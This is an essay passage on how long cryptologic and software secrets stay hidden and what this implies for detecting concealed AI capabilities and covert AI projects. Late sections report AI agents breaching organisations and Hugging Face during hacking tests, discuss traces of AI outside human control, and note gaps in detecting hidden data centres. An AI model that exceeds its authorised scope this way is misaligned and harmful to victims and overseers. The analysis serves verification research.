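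Western investigators looked for Soviet spies and sometimes caught them, but they had no comparable way to discover that a mathematician in Moscow had solved an American cipher. The fame of Weisband and Philby therefore does not show that the Soviets relied more on spies than on mathematics.

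## Collections in which the hidden cases can be counted

The Allies learned what Germany's codebreakers had achieved because they defeated Germany and captured many of the codebreakers and their files. Captured files include successes that would have come out anyway and ones that nobody would have mentioned, so a historian can count both. A register works equally well if a clerk enters each secret while it is new, before anyone knows how long it will stay secret.

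Suppose an agency acquired ten secrets ten years ago. Six have come out, after four years on average, and four are still hidden. An outsider sees only the six and puts the average life at four years. The agency's clerk has a list of all ten, and so knows that 40 per cent are still hidden and that each of those has lasted at least ten years. Statisticians call these four secrets right-censored, because the list includes them but not their end dates (a right-truncated list would leave them out). The ten secrets have lasted 6 × 4 + 4 × 10 = 64 years in total, and six have come out. If the yearly risk of disclosure is constant, the average life is therefore about 64 ÷ 6, or 10.7 years.

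Nobody outside the agencies has such a list for codebreaking ideas. Five other collections come near it in different ways.

### The captured German files

In the summer of 1944 Colonel George Bicher, who directed signals intelligence for the US Army in Europe, proposed seizing Germany's codebreaking centres as soon as its armies collapsed. In October the British and the US Navy joined him in a Target Intelligence Committee, or TICOM, whose teams followed the advancing Allied armies from April 1945. One team found Russian code material in a Saxon castle. The Army Security Agency's *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II* (1946) reports that the teams captured about 4,000 documents weighing five tons and that interrogations of German staff supplied most of the other information.

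Until then American cryptographers could not be sure which of their own systems were secure. They had relied on hints in decrypted German messages and on what prisoners told them. The new evidence covered six German organisations with about 30,000 people, and smaller ones in Italy, Hungary, Finland and elsewhere.

| Allied system | What Axis codebreakers achieved |
|---|---|
| SIGABA and the other high-grade American cipher machines | Nothing |
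| Combined Naval Cypher No. 3, for Atlantic convoys | Read almost all of it from the end of 1941 to the middle of 1943 |
| Military Intelligence Code No. 11, used by the US military attaché in Cairo | Read it in the summer of 1942, after someone had obtained the code |
| M-209, a field cipher machine | Read 10 to 30 per cent of intercepted messages, usually too late to use |
| Slidex and similar low-grade field codes | Read nearly everything |
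| State Department's Brown Code and Code A-1 | Read them, probably from 1938 and 1939, after obtaining them |
| One Army and one Navy strip cipher | Read them for short periods |

The Allies detected at least two of these losses during the war, both by reading German messages. In June 1942 British decrypts showed that the Germans in North Africa had a source with access to the Cairo attaché's reports. By most accounts the Americans changed his code at about the end of that month, though the Army Security Agency wrote that the Germans read it all summer. In 1943 decrypts showed that the Germans were reading the convoy cipher, which the Allies replaced in June. The Army Security Agency called this perhaps the most disastrous German success, because convoy losses in those eighteen months were six times as high as in any comparable period. President Roosevelt also distrusted the State Department's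 codes and sent delicate messages through the Navy, but this was only a suspicion.

Even with the files open, it is hard to calculate from these cases what proportion of Allied systems Germany broke, or how long the average break stayed hidden from the Allies. The agency's summary chart has 37 numbered entries for the United States and at least 46 for Bulgaria. Its compilers entered a system separately whenever they could not tell whether they had already listed it, so the chart may include many systems twice. They also recorded attempts that had recovered less than 5 per cent of a Bulgarian codebook. Two of the eight American systems the agency described as completely secure were Navy names for machines the Army called something else.

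The lags are not much better, because the end of the war cut all of them off. A German success from 1944 could stay hidden for about a year at most. Some records were lost in the retreat, and the prisoners may have boasted or withheld information.

The chart also records how far American codebreakers had got with the same systems, which is evidence that disclosed cases rarely provide. German Foreign Office cryptanalysts, for example, could read one Uruguayan diplomatic code completely, and the Americans could read almost all of it. The two hostile agencies had broken the code independently, and neither told the Uruguayans. Rediscovery therefore does not always lead to disclosure. It does so mainly when the second discoverer wants to publish, as the university cryptographers of the 1970s did.

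Few of the German successes required a new idea. Several of the most damaging came from theft or capture, and others were against codes that their users knew to be weak. Breaking the convoy cipher was a real cryptanalytic success, but the Germans did it with methods familiar to every large agency. The collection is therefore better evidence about how long one side can read another's messages than about how long an intellectual breakthrough stays hidden.

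The NSA did not release the 1946 synopsis to the public until 2009, 63 years after the Army wrote it. More recently, Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases thousands of WWII-era documents to National Archives* reported the agency's final transfer of TICOM material, which came to more than 29,000 pages.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the war, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it kept a register of these orders. An order stopped the examination of the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Gross (2019) counted about 11,200 applications under such orders, concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The Office rescinded nearly all the orders at once at the end of the war.

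This list of patent applications kept secret during the war is close to ideal, because officials chose the inventions before anyone knew which would matter and recorded every one, including the failures and trivial improvements. But we can't learn much from it about how long secrets naturally last, because the length of secrecy depended on when Germany and Japan surrendered. An inventor who applied in 1940 might wait five years, and one who applied in 1945 only a few months.

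Gross used that difference to measure the effects of secrecy. According to a summary by ITIF, an American technology think tank (*Fact of the Week*, 2019), later patents cited the 1945 secret inventions 15 per cent more often than the 1940 ones. This may be partly because the 1945 inventions were more useful to post-war industry, but other evidence also suggests that secrecy did harm. In his published study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross found that affected firms moved their patenting into other fields. In an earlier draft, he found that these effects lasted through at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder to sell the inventions and build on them.

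These effects could make rediscovery less likely to reveal secrets. If secrecy orders drive the people who know most about a subject into other work, fewer people remain who might rediscover an invention or build on it. The orders would then delay both news of the invention and later inventions that might have revealed it.

Gross also concluded that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. This is evidence that secrets can last, at least for a few years and when backed by law. It is weaker evidence that they can be kept from adversaries. At the end of 1944, Julius Rosenberg gave the Soviets a complete proximity fuze, one of the most closely guarded electronic devices of the war, while the American public still knew nothing about it.

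The few orders that officials did not rescind in 1945 may be the most interesting. Cryptography seems to have had unusually long delays. William Friedman, the American cryptanalyst who later reached the understanding with Boris Hagelin, applied for a patent on a cipher machine in July 1933 and received it in August 2000. A historian who looked only at the inventions released after the war would find no lag longer than about five years and would miss Friedman's 67-year wait.

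Congress made the system permanent in 1951. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures the Patent Office released under the Freedom of Information Act. In the 2018 fiscal year, the office rescinded 77 of almost 5,800 orders, or 1.3 per cent. If that pace continued, half of the orders would still be in force after about fifty years. Outsiders can count these hidden cases even though they cannot read them. But an order shows only that an official thought an invention sensitive, not how original it was.

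### A private stock of software flaws

A "zero-day" is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and an exploit is a program that uses such a flaw, for example to break into a computer. Governments and criminals buy exploits and keep them secret, because the maker will repair a flaw once it learns of it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. According to Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they wanted to know whether others knew of the flaws, how long the flaws stayed hidden from the public, and how often outsiders independently found and disclosed them.

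About 40 per cent of the flaws were still not public, according to Threatpost, a security news site. RAND could therefore include secrets that had not yet ended, as the clerk could in the earlier example. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws came out within 1.51 years, while another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to RAND's key findings, copied to a mailing list as Infowarrior's *Rand*.

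If the flaws had faced a constant yearly risk of exposure and stayed hidden for 6.9 years on average, a quarter would have been exposed within 2.0 years and a quarter would still have been hidden after 9.6. The real figures are close to these, except that the flaws were a little more likely to come out early. Flaws that survived their first few years do not seem to have become much safer with age, though Ross suggested that conspiracies might.

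RAND could not predict which flaws would last. The Intercept (2017) reports that software makers were no quicker to fix severe flaws than minor ones, and that flaws in widely available programs did not have shorter lives than others.

The yearly rediscovery rate was about 5.7 per cent. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) quotes a more exact figure of 5.76 per cent from the study. This rate and the average life measure different things. If outsiders' discoveries at that constant rate were the only way for a flaw to come out, the average life would be about 17 years, not 6.9. Some of the gap may come from flaws whose lives ended in other ways, such as the software upgrades that The Intercept says made exploits obsolete. The rate also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Another intelligence agency could have held the same exploits, just as American codebreakers and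 the German Foreign Office had both read the same Uruguayan code.

Critics doubted that one group's stock was representative of everybody's. *Zero Days, Millions in damage*, a review for the security think tank BASIC, criticised the study for a poor data set and flawed assumptions. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average shelf life he had seen was nearer one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). As a seller of new exploits, he had some reason to think that old ones don't last, but he also had experience of a different stock. RAND had accurate dates for only 61 per cent of its cases, or about 127 flaws. RAND's researchers thought the stock resembled what a sophisticated state might hold, but warned against applying the results to other kinds of data.

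### A higher rate from public reports

Herr and colleagues instead studied rediscovery using flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. They counted a serious flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it before the fix became public.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
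| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The gap between the two studies is widest for short periods. Within three months, other people had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones. RAND's figure for 90 days was below 1 per cent.

Both could be right. RAND measured from when its source privately found a flaw, possibly when nobody else was looking at nearby code. Herr and colleagues measured from when somebody reported a flaw, which is often when several people are examining the same code. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years after it entered the software, but then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

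The two collections also contain different kinds of flaws. RAND's source had chosen exploits for use, and about 60 per cent of them were for closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues used open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and included flaws that might be hard to exploit. Every flaw in their data had been reported to the software's maker, so their collection, unlike RAND's, leaves out flaws that nobody disclosed. It can be used to estimate how often two people find the same flaw, but not how long someone who keeps a flaw secret will remain the only one who knows about it.

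Their rates contain errors that push them both up and down. People have little reason to report a flaw after its repair is public, and record-keepers may not note a second report. OpenSSL's own records credit only one of the two discoverers of Heartbleed. But some people file the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward, and researchers who follow each other's work are not fully independent. Herr and colleagues corrected their paper after finding that Google's automatic testing system had created many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome. They also withdrew an estimate that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Nobody outside the government knew enough about its stock of flaws to justify that figure.

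In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, which showed outsiders part of that stock. Herr and colleagues note that somebody had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against reading this as a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, because nobody knows what part of the stock leaked. The sample is also far too small, since even if the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 to 72 per cent.

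Both studies used data from 2017 or earlier, so neither measures the rate in 2026, when AI systems also search code for flaws. The rate has probably risen. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties found it with the same testing program, and pointed out that a widely available tool is more likely to reach attackers too. AI models that many people can use should likewise lead different parties to the same flaws. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that previously only attackers had known about. Google's analysts had directed the search using signs of the attackers' preparations, so the rediscovery was not fully independent. Measuring the change in the rate would require repeating RAND's study with a recent stock of flaws, including those that are still secret.

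### The Snowden documents

The documents Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013 come from a codebreaking agency, but they are the least complete of the five collections. American investigators believed he had copied about 1.5 million documents. The journalists received tens of thousands and published only a small part of them.

The published material on encryption mostly described ways around it. In September 2013 The New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica described Bullrun, an NSA programme for defeating encryption on the internet. The agency obtained keys, broke into computers to read messages before they were encrypted or after they were decrypted, and spent about $250 million a year on a project that included persuading companies to weaken their products. The documents also appeared to confirm that the agency had planted a weakness in a standard method for generating random numbers.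 Two Microsoft researchers had shown in 2007 how such a weakness could work, so outsiders knew it was possible about six years before they had evidence that the NSA had done it. The Crypto AG allegations had followed a similar course.

There was much less about new mathematics. A secret budget request said that the United States was investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" but did not explain them. Documents from 2012 that Der Spiegel published in 2014 showed that the NSA still had serious trouble with some freely available encryption programs. In 2015 a group of academic cryptographers suggested how the agency might be reading many supposedly private network connections. Many connections used Diffie and Hellman's key exchange with the same few primes. After one enormous calculation for a prime, recovering the keys of everyone who used it would take relatively little computation.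 The method was already public, so if the group was right, the NSA's advantage lay mainly in money and computers.

The Snowden documents are good evidence that the NSA relied heavily on ways around encryption, but they do little to show that it had no great mathematical secret in 2013. The material passed through three filters before it reached the public, and each made a new way of solving ciphers less likely to appear than a programme for persuading companies. First, Snowden could copy only what he could reach, and the agencies kept the details of their cryptanalysis in more restricted compartments. A briefing on Bullrun told British analysts not to ask or speculate about the methods behind its successes. Second, Snowden chose what to take, and he was mainly concerned with surveillance that he thought the public should know about. Third, officials asked the newspapers not to publish the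 Bullrun story, and the editors went ahead but removed some details.

### Whether any rate carries over

| Collection | Cases counted | Does it include secrets that had not come out? | Main result | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICOM | Allied and other codes that the Axis attacked | Yes, where files or witnesses survived | About 18 months for the convoy cipher | Decrypts during the war, then Germany's defeat |
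| Wartime secrecy orders | Patent applications | Yes | About 11,200, nearly all released together | A government decision |
| RAND | Exploits in one private stock | Yes | 6.9 years on average, with 5.76% rediscovered a year | Discovery, repair or disclosure |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws reported to makers | No | 12.7% reported by more than one party | A report to the maker |
| Snowden | Published documents | No | No rate | A leak |

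Only the software studies give a yearly rate of rediscovery, but software flaws are probably the least like a great idea. People searching a program for flaws know it almost certainly has some, and they can usually tell when they have found one. Thousands may be testing the same code with the same tools. When James Ellis began thinking about encryption without a shared key, almost nobody else was looking for it, because most specialists assumed both sides needed one. The time it takes to rediscover a breakthrough of that kind includes the time until somebody else thinks of the question.

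The wartime orders are closer to a count of ideas, because a patent application has to describe something new, but most of the 11,200 inventions were surely modest. TICOM is the closest in subject, but the German files contain few new methods that could break many ciphers and that nobody outside had thought of, which are what we most want to count.

One way to adjust the RAND rate would be to allow for the number of people looking. Suppose that m outsiders are searching and that each has the same small chance r of finding the secret in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it within t years is roughly

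1 − exp(−mrt).

RAND's 5.76 per cent a year corresponds to an mr of 0.059, which gives 45 per cent over ten years. With a tenth as many people searching for something equally hard to find, the ten-year figure would be 6 per cent, and with ten times as many it would be over 99 per cent. We therefore can't apply RAND's rate to a secret breakthrough, because we don't know how many people were looking for the idea or how hard it was to find compared with a software flaw.

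We can't tell from the known cases which rate is right. At 5.76 per cent a year, outsiders would have had a 30 per cent chance of matching Ellis's idea within six years and a 61 per cent chance of finding differential cryptanalysis within sixteen. At the Android rate of 21.9 per cent, treated as a yearly risk, the chances would have been 77 and 98 per cent. The outcomes for both ideas are unsurprising at either rate, and we know of both ideas largely because outsiders found them.

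The rates do not transfer well even within software. They range from 3.5 to 21.9 per cent across the four projects that Herr and colleagues studied, and at three months their Chrome figure is more than nine times RAND's. Severity might be a better guide to importance. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that several people had found the same flaw in 16.9 per cent of its most severe cases and 28.1 per cent of the next most severe. If the most valuable secrets are also the hardest to find, a rate from ordinary flaws would be too high for breakthroughs. But RAND found no link between a flaw's severity and how long it lasted, so this pattern is uncertain.

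The NSA's internal technical journal, published since 1956, may be a better collection. A historian with clearance could list every new cryptanalytic method in, say, the 1970 issues, check which of them outsiders had published by 1980, 1990 and later, and release only the totals. These would show how often new ideas stayed hidden without revealing any that are still secret, though they would leave out methods that were too sensitive for the journal.

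## What follows for judging concealed AI capability

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by four authors at OpenAI, discusses how AI may change relations between states. It considers whether AI will shorten the time for which governments can keep secrets. The paper separates "social secrets", such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from "technological secrets", which are facts about how the world works. Its example of a technological secret is GCHQ's secret discovery of public-key cryptography. A clever enough person, or a good enough AI system, could in principle find such a secret without a spy or a stolen blueprint.

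In the same passage they argue that AI could also make a rival's secrets harder to see, because an AI system in a small data centre might make an advance that is "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". They thus accept a point from each side of the historical dispute, that outsiders can find an idea for themselves and that a small group can hide that it already has one.

GCHQ's case shows that the two points are compatible. Outsiders published the ideas two to six years after GCHQ had them, but did not learn until 1997 that GCHQ had been first. Similarly, a company whose AI system independently finds a rival's method gains the method without learning that the rival has it. People who worry about a concealed AI capability, meaning one that a developer or state has and outsiders do not know of, usually want to know who has it, and rediscovery does not reveal that.

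The precedent also fits some AI secrets better than others. GCHQ's three discoverers needed little more than paper, so satellites could not have detected their work. An AI company could hide a better training algorithm in much the same way, but a very large model would be harder to hide because training one takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Pruet and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone would notice a small data centre, but they list the visibility of such discoveries among the uncertainties that AI companies should help to resolve.

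### Other uses of the comparison

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* uses only one side of the history. It predicts that if AI systems learn to break public-key encryption, intelligence agencies will probably keep the results as closely guarded secrets. They would have a strong motive, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a method. As with the Soviet telegrams behind Venona, the senders can no longer protect what they have already sent. But the prediction assumes that an agency, or a company willing to keep quiet for one, makes the breakthrough first. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic voluntarily published codebreaking results by one of its models.

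In online arguments about whether the NSA might secretly be ahead in AI, some people point to the agency's old lead in cryptography. Others reply that agencies now mostly apply what companies invent, and that even differential cryptanalysis came from IBM. The NSA may have had that technique before IBM did, which weakens the example. Spending supports the reply better. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country, whereas no company in 1970 was outspending GCHQ on codebreaking.

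In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared AI with nuclear weapons. They proposed that states could deter one another from racing towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. This works only if rivals can detect such a project, and a guest commentator in AI Frontiers doubts that they can (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but they may not detect a better algorithm.

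The commentator's main example, DeepSeek-R1, is a poor example of concealment. The Chinese model's release in January 2025 surprised American officials and AI developers, but DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and the model on which it built R1 in December, and anyone could have tried both. The case is more like the Polish and French books on Enigma, which few readers noticed.

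Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that states can probably see much of each other's AI work as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, though they add that this could change. Their view and the commentator's partly concern different secrets, since the commentator worries most about ideas and Barnett and Scher describe large training projects.

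### Two errors and a test

Ultra stayed secret for 34 years, but it would be a mistake to treat that as typical and assume that outsiders would learn nothing about a hidden AI breakthrough for decades. The fact that nobody has exposed a secret AI breakthrough also doesn't prove that there is none.

Both errors are guesses about the same number, the chance that outsiders would have detected the secret by now if it existed. Call this chance d, and let p be the probability that we gave to the secret before looking. If outsiders never raise a false alarm, Bayes's rule, which we applied earlier to gaps in the historical record, gives the probability after silence as

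p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that some developer has a particular concealed capability, and no sign of it appears. If detection was 50 per cent likely, the probability falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3 per cent. If detection was only 10 per cent likely, it falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or 9.1 per cent. People who generalise from Ultra assume detection was almost impossible, so the silence barely changes their estimate. The probability falls to zero only if detection was certain, which is what people assume when they take the silence as proof that no developer has the capability.

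| Chance of detection (d) | Probability after silence, starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

We can't estimate d from the codebreaking record, because nobody knows how many secrets went undetected. Small differences in the estimated probability can still matter. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. A government might reasonably prepare for that if the probability were 5 per cent, and spend more on preparing if it were 9 per cent.

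The value of d also depends on how long outsiders have been looking. If they have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a capability in its first year, and the risk of detection stays constant, they have only a 29 per cent chance in the first six months. Six months of silence would reduce the 10 per cent to 7.3 per cent. Ultra was useful for years, but AI systems improve so quickly that a developer may need only six months of secrecy.

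Outsiders can also raise false alarms. The AI Frontiers commentator imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Suppose that outsiders detect a real secret half the time, but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. If the initial probability of a secret is again 10 per cent, an alarm would raise it only to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.09), or 36 per cent. Nearly two alarms in three would be false, so an alarm would be a weak basis for sabotage.

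### What came out in 2026

Several recent disclosures may seem to show that AI secrets come out within months. Anthropic's two July results came from Claude Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that was far along in evaluation for a future standard. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits, so a forger who had needed 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, would need about 2⁶⁴. The other modestly improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. Neither result threatens any system in use today.

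In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, so the model may lack some of the abilities the collection implies.

Other disclosures concerned accidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced the breaches to faulty evaluations going back to April. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI did not know for about a week what its agents had done, and the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that Hugging Face announced the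 attack before OpenAI had connected it with those agents.

| Disclosure | Counted from | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's codebreaking results | Publication of a safety report on a preview of Mythos, April | July | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | The Navier–Stokes claim, September | 6 October | About a month |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | The earliest evaluations involved, April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
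| Attack on Hugging Face | End of the attack, 13 July | 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's full account of that attack | End of the attack, 13 July | 26 August | About 6 weeks |

The first two lags start when the public heard of the model or its earlier work, because the discovery dates needed to calculate the true disclosure lags are missing. A discovery cannot be older than the model that made it, so the true lags were probably also months at most.

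These cases passed the same filter as Ultra and Venona, and right truncation affects them more because the period is so short. Suppose that new secrets began at a steady pace during the first nine months of 2026, with a constant risk of disclosure. Those disclosed by the end of that period would have an average lag of just under three months, whether the true average was two years or thirty. We would therefore expect to see lags of a few months in either case.

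Companies also choose which results to publish. Nobody depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could reveal the attack without endangering anyone's messages, and it gained some credit. A company that found a practical attack on a widely used cipher would have good reason to delay publishing it, at least until people could replace the cipher, and a government might ask it to wait longer. The published results don't show whether a company is keeping such an attack secret.

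Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate compares only released models, so it doesn't rule out a longer lead for a company that keeps a model secret. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, open models would match it about ten months after the company first had it. Imitators can also study a released model's answers, which they cannot do with a secret one. The four-month figure is therefore useful for judging how fast others catch up with a released model, but is probably too short for a secret one.

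### Companies and state programmes

Companies have more to gain from disclosure than codebreaking agencies do. They need customers, investors and recruits, and an impressive result helps attract all three. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced what their unreleased models had done. GCHQ had nothing to sell, and publicity could only have reduced the value of its work. This difference should raise our estimate of d for companies, which makes a company's silence stronger evidence than an agency's that there is no breakthrough to disclose.

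That applies mainly to abilities a company can sell or boast about. If a model is mainly useful for speeding up the company's own research, or if revealing an ability would attract thieves or regulators, the company may prefer to say nothing. It can also reveal what a model does without explaining how it works, so a method may stay secret much longer than an ability.

Staff movement shifts the estimate in the same direction. AI researchers often change employers, and they take ideas with them even when they take no documents. California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Wartime codebreakers had sworn an oath, faced prosecution if they talked, and had no rival employer to go to. An AI programme inside an intelligence agency would have similar protection, so a lack of leaks would be weaker evidence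 that it had no secret breakthrough.

The effect of staff movement may not last. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development today, but expects AI systems to do more and more of the research. In Grimes's model of leaks, the yearly risk of a leak is almost proportional to the number of people who know the secret, when that risk is small. If automation reduced that number from 1,000 to 50, the risk would fall to about a twentieth, regardless of Grimes's estimates of the risk per person. Automated researchers may expose secrets in other ways, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked a company and it noticed.

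Others can probably rediscover both companies' and states' breakthroughs quickly. Many laboratories use similar methods, and Mythos broke HAWK by combining tools that specialists already had, so another laboratory with a comparable model might well have found the same attack. A state programme that trained ordinary models on ordinary chips would be just as open to rediscovery. Its discoveries would be harder to reproduce if they depended on something outsiders lacked, such as intercepted messages. Rediscovery should shorten how long an idea gives anyone an advantage, but it raises d only if the second discoverer publishes and outsiders then ask who else had the idea.

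The boundary between companies and states is also unclear. The AI Frontiers commentator notes that leading Chinese firms must assist their government on request, and thinks Western spies would find them hard to infiltrate. But many of those firms release open models, which anyone can examine. A government might ask an American company to keep one result secret, and the company would still look open if it went on publishing others. The estimate for that kind of secret should be closer to the one for a state programme.

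### Searching for secret projects

The most useful recent work on d comes from research on how governments could enforce an international agreement to limit AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket might have. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

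The closest thing found to a detection rate comes from a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Even if those four were a random sample of small sites, the true detection rate for such sites could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). If we start from a 10 per cent chance that one secret small site exists, a search that finds nothing could therefore leave that chance anywhere from 4.3 to 10 per cent.

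A bigger problem with the sample is that it included only sites someone had already identified, because the tester had to know a data centre was there to know that the software had missed it. The codebreaking record has the same filter. A government that disguised its cooling equipment or put it underground would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

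Finding such sites would still not reveal most new ideas. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That is less than a thousandth of the capacity of the smallest site that the satellite software could reliably find, and Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so confirming a secret result might eventually take enough chips for someone to notice.

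Scher lists 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects, but he gives no detection rate for either. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Advocates of a halt have a reason to make enforcement sound easy, so his doubts about finding small projects deserve some weight. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart had already recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of "hoping to detect secret data centers".

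### Measures that would yield a detection rate

Nuclear inspectors at least have a target detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's aim of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material about 90 per cent of the time. In the table above, that rate would reduce a probability of 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The paper also uses the figure to infer that inspectors would miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. But the figure is a target, not a measured rate, and it applies to noticing that material is missing from a known stock, which is a different task from finding a secret plant.

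Tracking chips would come closest to the nuclear accounts. Factories can count every chip before anyone knows which ones will disappear, just as the wartime Patent Office registered inventions when it made them secret. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million (78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These counts limit how much computing power a secret project could have, but they don't give a detection rate, because traced chips may be doing secret work and untraced ones may belong to small firms that nobody has asked.

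Random inspections would let inspectors estimate what share of sites break the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. Such inspections would follow suspicions, so their results could not represent unsuspected sites. If inspectors instead visited 300 small data centres chosen at random and found no forbidden work, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of such centres had any. There may be 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, so up to about 300 could still be breaking the rules, and a secret cluster might be in a building that is not on the inspectors' list.

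Whistleblower programmes don't show what share of witnesses come forward, because nobody knows how many people saw something and said nothing. Sting operations could help estimate that share. Scher proposes that investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join. The investigators could also count how many of the people they approach report the offer. If 5 per cent did, and each decided independently, a real project that approached ten such people would have a 40 per cent chance of being reported. At 30 per cent, the chance would be 97 per cent. Real recruiters would choose more loyal people than investigators could, so the actual chance of a report would be lower.

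To measure how often outside evaluators find hidden abilities, a developer could train some models to have a secret ability, mix them with ordinary ones and see how many the evaluators identify. The detection rate would apply to the abilities the developer chose to plant, but it might be misleading for abilities nobody had thought of. The test would not help with a model whose existence the developer had concealed.

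Searches of public information have no comparable test yet. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) identify twelve kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave, such as unexpected network connections. They rate the feasibility of detecting each as high, medium or low, but give no probabilities. When they published in June 2026, they said they could not validate their methods because no real incident had been confirmed. The Hugging Face attack the following month could now serve as a test case. Investigators could check which of the twelve traces were publicly visible between 11 and 16 July, before outsiders had been told where to look. One case cannot establish a rate, and this one is known because the victim noticed, but finding no trace would still be informative.

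A continuous record inside the companies would be better still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. If those evaluators entered each important new ability in a sealed register on the day they first measured it, they could later publish how many entries had become public after three months, six months and a year. Like a count from the NSA's internal journal, the totals would include abilities that were still secret, but they would cover only companies that had let the evaluators in, and only what those companies showed them.
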